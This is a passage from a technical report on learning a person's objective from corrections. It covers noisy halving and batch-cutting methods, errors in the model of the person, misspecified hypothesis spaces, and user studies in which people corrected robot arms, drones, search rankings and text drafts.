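4. After enough rounds, take the candidates that held at least half of the total weight at some point. Propose each of them repeatedly, and settle on one that she accepts at least half the time.

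The true candidate ends up with most of the weight because its weight shrinks more slowly than the total. With $p = 0.9$, it agrees with about nine replies in ten, so on average a reply multiplies its weight by $0.9^{0.9} \times 0.1^{0.1}$, or about 0.72. The expected total falls by at least half with each reply. The true candidate's share therefore grows by a factor of about 1.44 per reply, and about 38 replies make up for a disadvantage of a million to one. In general, the expected number of replies is about $\log_2 N/(1-H)$, plus terms that grow more slowly than $\log_2 N$.

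The method also shows when small corrections are enough. Suppose a person has an order of ten films in mind and can correct a proposed ranking only by pointing out two neighbours in the wrong order. A learner that just swaps them can need 45 corrections, because each swap fixes only one of the 45 pairs. A learner that proposes a central ranking each time needs at most 21 truthful replies, because there are about 3.6 million rankings and each reply rules out at least half of those remaining. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe explain when this halving is possible. On a map with a point for every candidate and a road for every possible correction, some proposal always halves the set if the roads run both ways and each true correction is a step along a shortest route to the target.

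On the dial with $N$ positions, where a person could make $N-1$ tiny improvements in a row, the roads form a one-way loop. The general theorem then guarantees only that a reply removes one in every $N$ candidates.

Weak cuts like this are a bigger problem when some replies are false. If 10% of replies are false, the theorem's guarantee holds only when no possible correction agrees with more than about 78% of the total weight. Above that threshold, the proof can't show that the true candidate gains weight relative to the others.

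The learner must also know $p$, and noise can make the computation much harder. For rankings, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe give an efficient method when all replies are true. But they also prove that, for some error rates, no efficient method can sample rankings in proportion to their weights unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory holds. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (2022) builds on this model and on an extension to changing targets. It adds that learning is feasible only if fewer than half of the replies are false.

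### Cutting in batches

A learner can also keep the cuts but make them less strict. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, do this for comparisons between two robot motions. The learner collects a batch of $n$ comparisons and then counts how many of them each candidate agrees with:

$$V(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(\text{chosen}_j) \ge r(\text{other}_j)\big].$$

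The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so $V(r)$ is the number of votes for candidate $r$. A strict learner keeps only the candidates with all $n$ votes, so one false reply eliminates the true objective. The robust version assumes that at most a share $\gamma$ of each batch is false and keeps every candidate with at least $(1-\gamma)n$ votes, rounded down. With ten comparisons and $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate needs eight votes, and the true objective always gets at least that many if the assumption is correct.

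The candidates in the experiments were neural networks, which the learner couldn't list one by one. So it kept a sample of 16 networks that had survived the cuts so far, and asked about a pair of motions only if at least five of the 16 disagreed with the others.

For truthful replies, the paper proves that the number of comparisons grows no faster than

$$\zeta\left(d\log\zeta + \log\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\delta}\right)\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

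Here $\epsilon$ is the share of the person's choices that the learned objective may still predict wrongly, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of comparisons for which the candidates can give every possible combination of answers, and $\zeta$ measures how many pairs of motions the nearly correct candidates still disagree about. If the pairs came at random, the number of comparisons would grow roughly as $d/\epsilon$, so cutting the error from 10% to 1% would take ten times as many. With pairs chosen by disagreement, the same cut takes only about twice as many. But the bound doesn't cover false replies, and the lenient rule can keep a wrong candidate for many batches if it errs on one comparison in ten.

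Xie and colleagues tested batch cutting on six simulated robot tasks against a standard method that fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the replies. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, and the researchers flipped some of its replies at random. The table gives average scores over five runs on three of the tasks, with the standard method first and batch cutting second.

| Task (score with the true reward) | No false replies | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
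|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart (149) | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Make a two-legged figure walk (473) | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Make a humanoid stand up (210) | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

Batch cutting held up much better as the errors increased, although the results varied between runs. On the humanoid task, it did better with 10% false replies than with none, probably by chance. When 20% of the replies were false, the learner also used more comparisons: 800 instead of 500 on the first task, 1,200 instead of 800 on the second and 1,500 instead of 1,000 on the third.

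Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the true error rate in these tests, which favoured the method. On the walking task, with 20% of replies false, they also tried a $\gamma$ of 30%, which made little difference, and a $\gamma$ of zero, which hurt performance badly. An overestimate therefore seems safer than an underestimate, though it probably requires more comparisons.

The assumption about $\gamma$ is also stronger than it looks, since it limits the number of errors in *every* batch. Suppose a person errs independently one time in five, and the learner sets $\gamma = 0.2$ with batches of ten. A batch then contains more than two errors about 32% of the time. If any such batch makes the learner rule out the true objective, the probability that the objective is still a candidate after ten batches is only about 2%. A cautious learner would have to set $\gamma$ well above the average error rate.

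### Small errors in the model of the person

The Boltzmann model assumes a formula for how errors arise, though it does not need a limit on their number. According to the formula, a person almost never gets an important choice wrong, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however much is at stake.

A short original calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a user's choices follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.1$ per euro, except that 1% of the time she presses the opposite button. Avoiding a dangerous route is worth 1,000 euros to her, so she would choose the safe one every time if it weren't for these slips. The learner sees her choose it 99% of the time. If it knows $\beta$ but not about the slips, it works backwards from the formula and concludes that safety is worth

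$$\frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 46 \text{ euros}.$$

It would reach the same figure if safety were worth a million euros to her. The inferred value can be wrong by any amount, even though the model's prediction of her behaviour is off by only one percentage point.

This error can also change what the learner does. Suppose a window seat and a quiet carriage are each worth 60 euros to her. The same calculation puts each at about 44 euros, or 88 together, so the learner will take the dangerous route to get her both. More replies of the same kind will only make the learner more confident.

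*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is about how the inferred reward depends on the model of the person, and its experiments include demonstrations by people. Xie and colleagues cite earlier tests in which PEBBLE, a well-known method based on the Bradley–Terry model, lost 20% of its performance when 10% of the replies were false.

### What silence means

Most proposals get no reply. The person may be satisfied, may not have looked, or may have seen a fault and decided it was not worth correcting.

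Let $q$ be the chance that she corrects a proposal she would object to. If she never corrects a good proposal, each silent round multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by $1/(1-q)$. Three silent rounds raise the odds a thousandfold if $q = 0.9$, but only by a factor of about 1.4 if $q = 0.1$. A learner that assumes $q = 0.9$ when it is really 0.1 will soon be almost certain that she approves of something she has barely looked at. If she can't see the fault, such as emissions that don't appear on the ticket, then $q$ is zero and her silence is no evidence that the proposal is good.

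The learner of Amin and colleagues, which acts on the centre of an ellipsoid, avoids this risk by changing nothing when the person is silent. In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's method, by contrast, "yes" has the strongest effect of any reply because it agrees with only one candidate. If 90% of replies are true, each "yes" multiplies the odds of the proposed candidate against any other by nine. That update is reasonable if the person has checked the whole proposal, but a learner that counts silence as "yes" would make the same update whenever she looked away.

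The last step, which proposes a surviving candidate repeatedly, can also fail. For one survivor and an overall failure chance of 5%, the formula gives about 15 repetitions. This works if errors in the replies are independent. But a person who overlooks a fault once is likely to overlook it again, so 15 approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

When the person misses some mistakes, the learner also makes more mistakes than it receives corrections. With a million candidates, the halving algorithm needs at most 19 corrections. If the person has a 20% chance of noticing each mistake, and the learner changes only when corrected, it makes an average of five mistakes per correction. It would therefore make up to 95 mistakes on average, of which she would miss 76.

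The safety-limit method of Xie and colleagues does use the absence of an intervention as evidence. It assumes that everything the robot did before the person hit the emergency stop was safe by her standards, and it makes a second cut with every correction on that basis. If she reacts half a second late, when the robot has already crossed her limit, the second cut removes her true weights.

Even if the robot infers nothing from the absence of corrections, it learns little about the places where nobody corrects it. In the drone game, players taught a drone to fly through a gate on its way to targets that were higher than the gate. The drone kept climbing, so most corrections came near the top edge, and the learned limit matched the gate only there. Xie and colleagues expect the same drone to fail if its target is below the gate. They suggest using more varied targets, which would give people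 a reason to correct the drone along the other edges.

### When no candidate is right

So far, the candidates have included the true objective at the start, and the danger was eliminating it. Under *misspecification*, the candidates never include the true objective. The version space may then become empty, which reveals the problem, but it may instead settle on a wrong objective without any sign that something is wrong.

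Suppose the travel assistant's user hates travelling overnight, but the assistant considers only price, time and carbon. It values saving an hour at $a$ euros and avoiding a kilogram of carbon dioxide at $b$ euros. When she changed the 80-euro flight to a 90-euro train that took five hours, it inferred that $b \ge (10 + 3a)/180$. The next week, a train with the same duration and emissions costs 85 euros but runs overnight. The assistant books it, and she changes it to the same 80-euro flight, which implies that $b \le (5 + 3a)/180$. No values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy both conditions, so the version space is empty and the assistant can detect that something is wrong.

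Now suppose that the overnight train costs 90 euros and takes nine hours. When she replaces it with the flight, the assistant concludes that $b \le (10 + 7a)/180$, which is consistent with the first correction. It attributes her change to travel time, so it may avoid long daytime trains that she would enjoy, and it will book a five-hour train that runs overnight.

A larger hypothesis space makes the second outcome more likely. In the first case, the contradiction appeared only because the assistant had assumed she would rather pay less. If it had allowed for people who like paying more, it could have explained both corrections and would have found no contradiction.

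A learner with $d$ weights, each of which can be positive or negative, can explain any $d$ corrections whose feature differences $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are linearly independent, whatever the person's real reasons were. This is because some set of weights always gives $w \cdot v_i = 1$ for every correction. Cover's counting theorem implies that even if the person answers $2d$ comparisons by tossing a coin, some set of weights fits all the answers half the time, provided that the feature differences are in general position. A learner with 1,000 weights therefore has an even chance of finding an objective consistent with 2,000 coin tosses.

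An empty version space doesn't show why it is empty, either. The coactive learner of Teso and colleagues responds by asking the user for a missing feature, but the user may simply have made a mistake. Counting the contradictions can help if the learner knows roughly how often the user makes mistakes. If 10% of the user's replies are mistaken on average, the true objective would disagree with 20 or more of 100 replies only about 0.2% of the time. So if every candidate disagrees with at least 20, either the user makes more mistakes than the learner assumed or the true objective isn't among the candidates.

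### A certificate for one kind of misspecification

The safety-limit method of Xie and colleagues includes a test for misspecification. They prove that if the true weights lie outside the robot's starting box, the region of remaining candidates shrinks towards the edge of the box and its volume falls to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the region kept some point well inside the box. The true weights lie outside the box, but they and a small ball around them agree with every correction. Every cut is flat, so if two points remain after all the cuts, every point on the straight line between them remains too. The lines from the inside point to the ball form a cone, and the part of this cone inside the box has a volume greater than zero. This contradicts the region's volume shrinking to zero.

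In practice, once the robot has used up the corrections that the theory allows, it checks whether its guess is very close to the edge of the box. In a simulated pendulum task, the true weights were 0.6 and 1.0, but the box allowed only values from $-1$ to 0.8. The guess moved steadily towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

The test detects a box that is too small, but the proof doesn't cover missing features. The proof assumes that true weights on the same features lie outside the box and agree with every correction. If a person cares about something the robot doesn't measure, such weights may not exist. The region can then become empty, or it can shrink around a wrong answer in the middle of the box, and the test would not detect the problem.

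False corrections can make the test raise a false alarm by pushing the guess to the edge of the box when the true weights are inside. They can also make it miss true weights that are outside the box by keeping the guess away from the edge. Even without false corrections, the test can raise a false alarm if the true weights lie just inside the edge. The robot can't distinguish these cases by the position of its guess alone.

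### Corrections that no candidate explains

A robot can judge each correction as it arrives instead of waiting until every candidate in the version space has been ruled out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it concludes that she wants it closer to the table. In their method, the robot estimates how relevant each correction is to the objectives it can represent, and learns less from a correction that seems less relevant.

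*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops this by having the robot estimate $\beta$ from the person's input instead of fixing it in advance. A low estimate means none of the robot's candidates explains what she did. At a low $\beta$, all candidates predict her behaviour about equally well, so the robot hardly changes its beliefs.

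A simplified original calculation shows the effect. The robot has two equally likely candidates, one in which a lower arm is better and one in which a higher arm is better. A push can lower or raise the arm by up to one unit. The person pushes the arm away from herself three times, and each push also lowers it by 0.1 units.

With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the robot puts the odds that she wants the arm lower at 20 to 1. But if she did want that and had a $\beta$ of 5, she would have pushed it down by about 0.8 units on average. The $\beta$ that best fits a drop of 0.1 units is only about 0.3, which gives odds of 1.2 to 1. If she had pushed the arm down by 0.9 units each time, the best-fitting $\beta$ would have been about 10, and the robot would have been practically certain.

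The 2020 paper shows the same contrast with a robot that carries a coffee mug and represents only its distance from the table. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ learned roughly the right weight when the person pushed the arm closer to the table. When she tried to keep the mug upright, the same robot learned weights she had not intended, and its behaviour swung back and forth. The robot that estimated $\beta$ gave these pushes a low $\beta$ immediately and learned far less from them.

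However, this robot still doesn't keep the mug upright, as the paper acknowledges. Ignoring a correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but the person has to keep making the correction. A clumsy push meant to correct something the robot *does* understand can also look irrelevant, so the robot may ignore some corrections it could have learned from.

### Teaching the missing feature

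A robot that recognises that its features don't explain a correction can ask a person to teach it the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) builds on Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), in which a person teaches the robot a new feature with a few *feature traces*. To teach "don't move over the laptop", the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns the feature as a quantity that falls steadily along each trace. The person teaches one feature at a time, which is much less work than demonstrating the whole task.

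Correcting the robot by moving its arm can still be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup and the edge of the table. Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene, until she finds the motion acceptable. Since the robot's path hasn't changed, the improvement must come from the object she moved.

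They compared FERL with three models of their own. One uses hand-designed descriptions of where each object is relative to the robot's hand, and the other two are graph networks that learn these relations. When the cup stood beside the laptop, no model learned from movements of the arm that the laptop was the object that mattered. With traces in which the laptop moved, the model with hand-designed relations learned something close to the right feature. The graph networks marked too wide an area as off limits, and FERL couldn't connect the feature with the laptop.

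In a third task, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned to avoid the laptop with both open and closed cups. The graph networks reduced the error for the closed cup almost to zero. A person can therefore teach a missing feature only if the robot has the inputs needed to build it.

The evidence is preliminary because Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and did not test the method with other users. They knew which feature was missing and how to isolate it, whereas an ordinary user may only know that the robot is doing something she dislikes.

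### How many features to include

Each additional feature the learner includes raises the number of corrections. For weights between $-1$ and 1 and an acceptable ball of radius 0.1, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives a limit of 276 corrections for ten features and about 1,240 for 20. The tighter limit from Khachiyan's inequality doubles, from about 136 to 272. Both limits rise even if the person cares about none of the new features. But if she cares about a feature that was left out, the learner may fail however many corrections she makes.

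Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the user is satisfied. This keeps the number of corrections low, but it depends on the user having seen the robot in situations where a missing feature matters. In the drone game, players could be satisfied with a drone that had learned only the top edge of the gate.

Worst-case limits can also overstate how much data a learner needs when its hypothesis space is large. The networks in the batch-cutting experiments had more than 130,000 adjustable weights, yet on the three tasks in the table the learner used only 500 to 1,000 truthful comparisons. It needed only an objective that produced good behaviour on the task, and many settings of the weights could provide one. The same flexibility makes misspecification hard to detect, because a network of this size can probably fit almost any set of a thousand replies, including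 false ones.

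## Studies of people correcting robots and search results

People can teach robots short tasks with a few corrections. In two studies with 32 novices, robots that learned from the direction of each correction succeeded in 84% to 98% of attempts, and the successful attempts took 3 to 17 corrections on average. Those averages are far below the worst-case limits, most likely because people stop correcting once the robot moves acceptably, which can happen long before it has found the right weights.

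### How a push changes the weights

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated a person's push on a robot as evidence about the hidden weights of her objective. This makes sense only if the push is intentional, not accidental. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that pushes are often intentional corrections of a robot that is doing the task wrong.

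A push happens at one moment, but the objective scores whole paths, so the robot has to guess which path she had in mind. It does this by spreading the push over the rest of its plan. Jin and colleagues write this step as

$$\bar{u} = u + M^{-1}a,$$

where $u$ is the plan, $a$ is the push and $M$ is a matrix that makes neighbouring moments move together. Suppose the plan has three points between a fixed start and a fixed end. With a simple choice of $M$ (2 on the diagonal and $-1$ next to it), a push that lifts the middle point by 20 cm also lifts the points on either side by 10 cm.

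The robot then compares the features of the two paths and shifts its weights towards the new one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(\phi(\bar{u}) - \phi(u)\big).$$

This is the preference perceptron's update with a step size $\eta$, which sets how much the robot learns from each push. Bajcsy and colleagues derived it differently, as an approximation to the most probable weights given the push.

The update changes the weight of every feature the push affected, whether or not she meant to affect it. If the push lifts the three points by 40 cm in total and also tips the cup slightly, the robot infers that she likes both height and a tilted cup. She then has to correct the tilt with another push, which may have side effects of its own.

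*Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes a follow-up by the same group, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. Real users don't give corrections that isolate exactly what they want changed, so the robot in the follow-up updates only the feature that the push changed most. According to Ngui and colleagues, this reduced unintended learning.

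Because the robot changes only one weight per push, someone who wants the cup both higher and more upright has to push at least twice. If a push meant to raise the cup happens to tilt it more than it lifts it, the robot changes only the wrong weight. Which feature changed most also depends on the units, since the same tilt is a number 57 times larger in degrees than in radians, so the designer has to put the features on a common scale first. Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from pushes that its features can't explain, and it uses the effort of each push to judge this. If the person could have made the same change to the objective with an easier push, she probably meant something else.

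### Five tasks taught by direction

Jin and colleagues compared this kind of update with their own cutting method, which ignores the size of a correction. They recruited 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college, all new to the task, to teach two simulated robots through a keyboard. One was an arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and the other was a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to fly through a gate and land. Only the volunteer could see the obstacle or the gate. Each volunteer taught each robot five times with each method, in varying order and without knowing which method was running. With the older method, the length of the key press set the size of the correction.

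Xie and colleagues tested their method for learning safety limits with 15 students at Arizona State University. This study, too, used a simulated drone with a gate and a simulated arm that had to reach through a narrow slot. The standard for success in the drone game was stricter than Jin and colleagues', because the drone had to get through the gate six times in a row as its target changed. The initial safety limit was so restrictive that the drone wouldn't approach the gate until the player corrected it.

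The same 15 students then taught a real robot arm to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour water into the sink on the way. They corrected the arm by moving it by hand. The nozzle stayed sealed until the student was satisfied, and then the arm had to get more than 50 grams of water into the sink. In one trial, the arm could pour into the sink after three corrections, but the student still disliked the height and angle of the pot, which took two more corrections to fix.

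The first four rows of the table come from Jin and colleagues and the rest from Xie and colleagues. An attempt failed if it went over the maximum number of corrections. In the studies by Xie and colleagues, it also failed if the user gave up or, in the pouring task, if too little water reached the sink.

| Task | What the robot used | Attempts | Success | Corrections per successful attempt | Maximum allowed |
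|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm around an obstacle | Direction and size | 85 | 80% | 11.2 | 20 |
| Arm around an obstacle | Direction | 85 | 98% | 3.7 | 20 |
| Quadrotor through a gate | Direction and size | 85 | 82% | 12.2 | 15 |
| Quadrotor through a gate | Direction | 85 | 94% | 3.3 | 15 |
| Drone through a gate, six times | Direction | 150 | 89% | 15.7 | 25 |
| Arm through a slot | Direction | 150 | 89% | 16.5 | 25 |
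| Real arm pouring water | Direction | 75 | 84% | 6.9 | 15 |

The real arm needed fewer corrections than the simulated one. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because pouring leaves more room for error than reaching through a slot, and because people judge a robot's motion better in person than on a screen. The real arm also failed slightly more often, perhaps because most of the students had never handled a robot and corrected it timidly.

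### The size of a correction

The older method assumes that the size of a correction is meaningful, so it treats a long press as a request for a large change. In Jin and colleagues' games, using the size roughly tripled the number of corrections. It also lowered the success rate, though the evidence for this is weaker (p-values of about 0.03 in both games).

The limit on corrections complicates the comparison, because a quadrotor round ended in failure after 15. Successful rounds with the older method took 12.2 corrections on average, so some of the failed rounds might have succeeded with more. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap in success rates while widening the gap in the number of corrections.

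Players also needed practice to get the size right. With the older method, they lost an average of 0.8 of their five rounds with the arm before they began to succeed consistently, compared with none with the directional method. Ten of the 17 said afterwards that the robot using the directional method seemed much smarter.

One player's round with the quadrotor shows why a cutting method can cope with overshooting. The player pressed "up" twice during the first flight and "down" during the second. One weight that affects the drone's height was initially known only to lie between $-8$ and 8, and the robot's guess for it went from 0 to about $-4$ and then back to about $-1.9$. The "down" didn't contradict the "up", because each correction applied to a different flight, and together they bounded the weight from both sides.

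Simulations gave similar results. On the pendulum task of Jin and colleagues, the older method learned slowly but steadily when each correction had a size of 0.0008. At 0.00125, it learned faster, but the motion suddenly got worse after about 30 corrections. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, another method that took the size of each correction literally needed about 240 corrections on average to reach the accuracy that their method reached in 12.

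The size of a *physical* push may still be useful. The players in these games set the size of a push by how long they held down a key, and the researchers chose how to convert seconds into force, whereas someone with a hand on the arm can feel how far it has moved. A fair test would compare the two methods on the same pushes.

### Why so few corrections were enough

The players needed far fewer corrections than the theory allows. With a precision of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula of Jin and colleagues gives a limit of 50 corrections for the arm's five weights and 123 for the quadrotor's seven. The players needed about 4 for the arm and 3 for the quadrotor. The drone of Xie and colleagues had 20 weights, each starting somewhere between $-80$ and 100. For that many weights, their formula for $K$ can't give a limit below 342, even if the acceptable weights fill the largest ball that fits in the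 starting box. The players needed about 16 corrections for the drone. (The figures 50, 123 and 342 are original calculations.)

The limits cover the least helpful corrections that still point the right way, and players who want to win won't choose those. A more important reason, given by Jin and colleagues, is that the robot's motion improves faster than its weights. In their pendulum simulation, the motion was right after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20. The simulated user kept correcting until the weights were right, but a player stops when the robot gets past the obstacle.

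The robot may have learned little by the time it succeeds. In one round with the arm, the player pressed "left" twice and "down" once, and the arm cleared the obstacle. The first press halved the range of one weight, which had started between $-3$ and 3. At the end, two of the five weights still had their starting values. Other players succeeded with different corrections, so many settings of the weights must have been good enough.

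These counts therefore measure how quickly people can get one robot through one task, not whether the robot learned the person's objective. If it didn't, problems can appear later, as with the drone that learned only the top edge of its gate.

The averages also leave out every failed attempt. In the pouring task, 12 of the 75 attempts failed. Counting each as 15 corrections would raise the average from 6.9 to about 8.2, but that still favors the method, because some of those robots might never have learned, however long the student continued. In the drone game, the number of corrections varied widely, with an average of 15.7 and a standard deviation of 10.6. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the longer flight, which gave players more places and moments to step in.

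### Clicks as corrections

Every method in this report relies to some extent on corrections being improvements. Xie and colleagues didn't report how often people made wrong corrections, but a study of web search gives a rough figure.

Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of web searches by 16 students, who were not asked to correct anything. For each query, the researchers built a "corrected" ranking by moving the pages the student had clicked to the top. Based on people's judgments of how relevant the pages were, this ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and neither for the rest.

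So about one in seven of the clicks that changed the ranking's quality made it worse. That is a good rate for feedback that takes the user no extra effort, but if the errors are independent, a learner that discards every candidate that conflicts with a correction has only about a 5% chance of keeping the true objective after 20 corrections. A learner that allows for errors would need at least 49 of these corrections, or about 70 searches, to pick out one candidate from a million, even if each correction split the candidates evenly.

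The percentages also don't show whether the clicks are $\alpha$-informative, because a ranking can be better 60% of the time and still improve by very little. A click on a search result isn't much like a push on a robot, because the student clicks to read the page and has no particular reason to think about what the search engine will learn from it.

### When people step in

The learners described so far mostly use what a person changed. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treats the time at which the person stepped in as separate evidence. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. They could stop the arm at any point and show it a better way to continue.

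Wang turns each correction into comparisons of two kinds. The first kind captures how the person corrected the arm. The learner assumes that her path is better than the one the robot was about to take, and compares the two paths either as wholes or at each of 30 matching moments. The second kind captures when she stepped in, based on what the robot did beforehand. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse in the person's view until she intervened, so each moment was better than the next. Another assumes that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

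A neural network then learns a value for each moment that fits these comparisons. Wang tested how well the values could be used to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how many seconds would pass before she stepped in. The table gives results from the runs used to choose the settings. The error in the inferred goal is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the learner's beliefs about the goal match the target exactly.

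| Evidence | Assumption | Error in the inferred goal | Error in the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | Her whole path is better | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| How | Her path is better at each of 30 moments | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| When | Behaviour got steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| When | Behaviour improved, then got worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Timing clearly carries information, since a learner given only what happened before each correction, and nothing about the correction itself, still inferred the goal fairly well. Wang concludes that "when" and "how" complement each other because each was better at one of the tasks. But a learner that combined the two wasn't significantly better on either task than the one that assumed steady decline, so the evidence for needing both is weaker than it appears from the table.

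The results give less support to the idea that people correct a fault as soon as it appears. If a person waits while the robot's behaviour gets worse, her correction comes later than the fault. This matters for the safety-limit method of Xie and colleagues, which assumes that everything before an emergency stop was safe. They also mention a possible delay between a person's correction and the robot's recorded state as one reason the pouring arm sometimes failed.

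Wang's learner assumes this decline from the start. Wang did not measure it, since the people never said what they thought of the robot from moment to moment. Shuffling each sequence of values made five of the six models less accurate at predicting the time of the next correction, which suggests that order matters. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing all earlier moments with all later ones. Wang interprets a correction as revealing something about recent changes and much less about how the person would rank everything the robot had done.

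People can give corrections early as well as late. Jin and colleagues had one novice teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate. On the third flight, the drone detected that it was about to hit the gate and stopped itself, but the user had already pressed the key to steer it away. It flew through the gate on the fourth flight. This is only an anecdote from one user and one run, but Xie and colleagues assume this kind of anticipation.

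Most of the mathematics relies on weighted sums, which fit people's corrections poorly in Wang's study. When the learner had to use a weighted sum of seven sensible features of the robot's motion instead of a neural network, the errors in the inferred goal rose to between 1.6 and 2.9, even though the task was a simple pick-and-place. Better features might have closed this gap. The convergence proofs for cutting planes don't carry over to the neural network.

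Wang acknowledges as a major limit that no robot acted on the learned values. The work tests whether those values reveal the goal and predict corrections, not whether a robot that uses timing would need fewer corrections later. The learner also had the true goals during training, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have. But the learner worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen, so at least some of what it learned about timing applies to other people.

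### How the robot's record affects corrections

Most learners treat a correction as a response only to the current proposal. Wang's data come from a 2025 experiment that tested how a robot's competence and the legibility of its motion affect the corrections it gets. Motion is legible if an onlooker can tell early on where the robot is heading. Wang reports that people's decisions to step in didn't always match whether the robot was succeeding.

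One possible explanation is legibility, or how easily a person can tell where a robot is going. If an arm swings wide on its way to the right shelf, a person may misread where it is going and correct it unnecessarily. The learner then treats the correction as evidence that the arm had the wrong goal.

A robot's competence could distort corrections in a way that is harder to notice, by making its owner less attentive. Suppose a robot makes ten mistakes in its first week and its owner corrects nine of them. After a month with few mistakes, she pays less attention, and when it again makes ten mistakes in a week, she corrects only three. Corrections have fallen by two thirds, although the robot is no better. Researchers who measured only the decline in corrections would mistake this for learning, so they also need to count the uncorrected mistakes.

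People's corrections also change with practice. The players who lost early rounds while they worked out how long to hold a key gave different corrections by the end, even for the same flight path. A learner that weights all their corrections equally treats the early, clumsy ones as being as good evidence as the later ones.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues propose moving the objects instead of changing the robot's motion, which avoids many of the side effects of a push. In the model that describes objects by their position relative to the robot's hand, moving the laptop 10 cm to the left changes the laptop's relative position just as moving the hand 10 cm to the right would, but it doesn't change the relative position of a cup next to the laptop. The proposed system uses extended reality, so the user handles a virtual robot and virtual objects. She can move the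 robot into positions that would be dangerous for a real one, or swap an empty cup for a full one to show that the contents matter.

The user can also show the robot what she doesn't care about. Ngui and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, so they added traces with a closed cup and labeled every point on them as equally good. The studies of pushes and key presses had no such feedback, so a robot had to infer that the user didn't care when she made no correction.

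Ngui and colleagues haven't yet tested this with ordinary users, but they plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects. A person's intentions could be unclear here too. Someone who moves her laptop may want the robot to keep away from laptops, or she may just want to use the laptop. And if she would rather leave it where it was, she has to rearrange her desk just to correct the robot.

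### Longer use and other people

All 32 people who taught robots by direction came from two American universities, and 29 were men. Older people or people with limited strength might push a robot arm differently. The samples are also too small to reveal rare failures. The drone game had 150 attempts, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts had only about a 14% chance of appearing. This may not matter much for a robot that pours water, but Xie and colleagues suggest using the same method for corrosive or toxic liquids.

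The tasks were also short. In Jin and colleagues' games, an arm movement lasted ten seconds and a flight lasted five, and the player had nothing to do but watch. Under a mistake bound, though, the last correction can come after years of use. None of these studies followed anyone long enough to see whether people still notice a mistake after the robot has been right for months, or whether they still want what they wanted at the start.

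Most importantly, the researchers chose the objective. Players had to get a robot past an obstacle whether or not they cared about obstacles, and everyone could see whether they had succeeded. This makes the experiment clean but removes much of what makes preferences hard to learn. Someone teaching a robot her own preferences may discover them only as she goes, like the people searching for housing in the studies by Viappiani and colleagues. Her tenth correction can then contradict her first without either being a mistake. The pouring task came closest to testing this because each student decided when the motion was good enough, but the researchers still judged the robot's success by weighing the water.

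## Edits and spoken corrections to text assistants

People who edit an assistant's draft correct it as part of their own work, so collecting their edits takes no extra effort. They also have their own goals, whereas researchers assigned the goals in the robot games. But an edit shows only what changed, so the learner has to infer the reason.

Suppose an assistant drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday!" and the user changes it to "The meeting is on Wednesday." The day was wrong, so changing it reveals nothing about her taste. She may have removed the exclamation mark because she dislikes exclamation marks, in which case the assistant should leave them out of every email. If she removed it because this email goes to her boss, the assistant should leave them out of some emails, such as those to her boss. If she removed it because the meeting is about redundancies, the edit may have no bearing on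 the next email.

People's requests can also be ambiguous. *Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for lasting preferences in 1,445 work prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. Follow-up requests, such as one to make "this" simple enough for a primary school student, often made sense only alongside the previous answer. The participants also didn't think a prompt counted as a preference unless it reliably produced good results. One participant would reword a prompt that performed badly even if it described the right goal. People's instructions therefore partly reflect what gets good results from the assistant.

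### Writing the preference down

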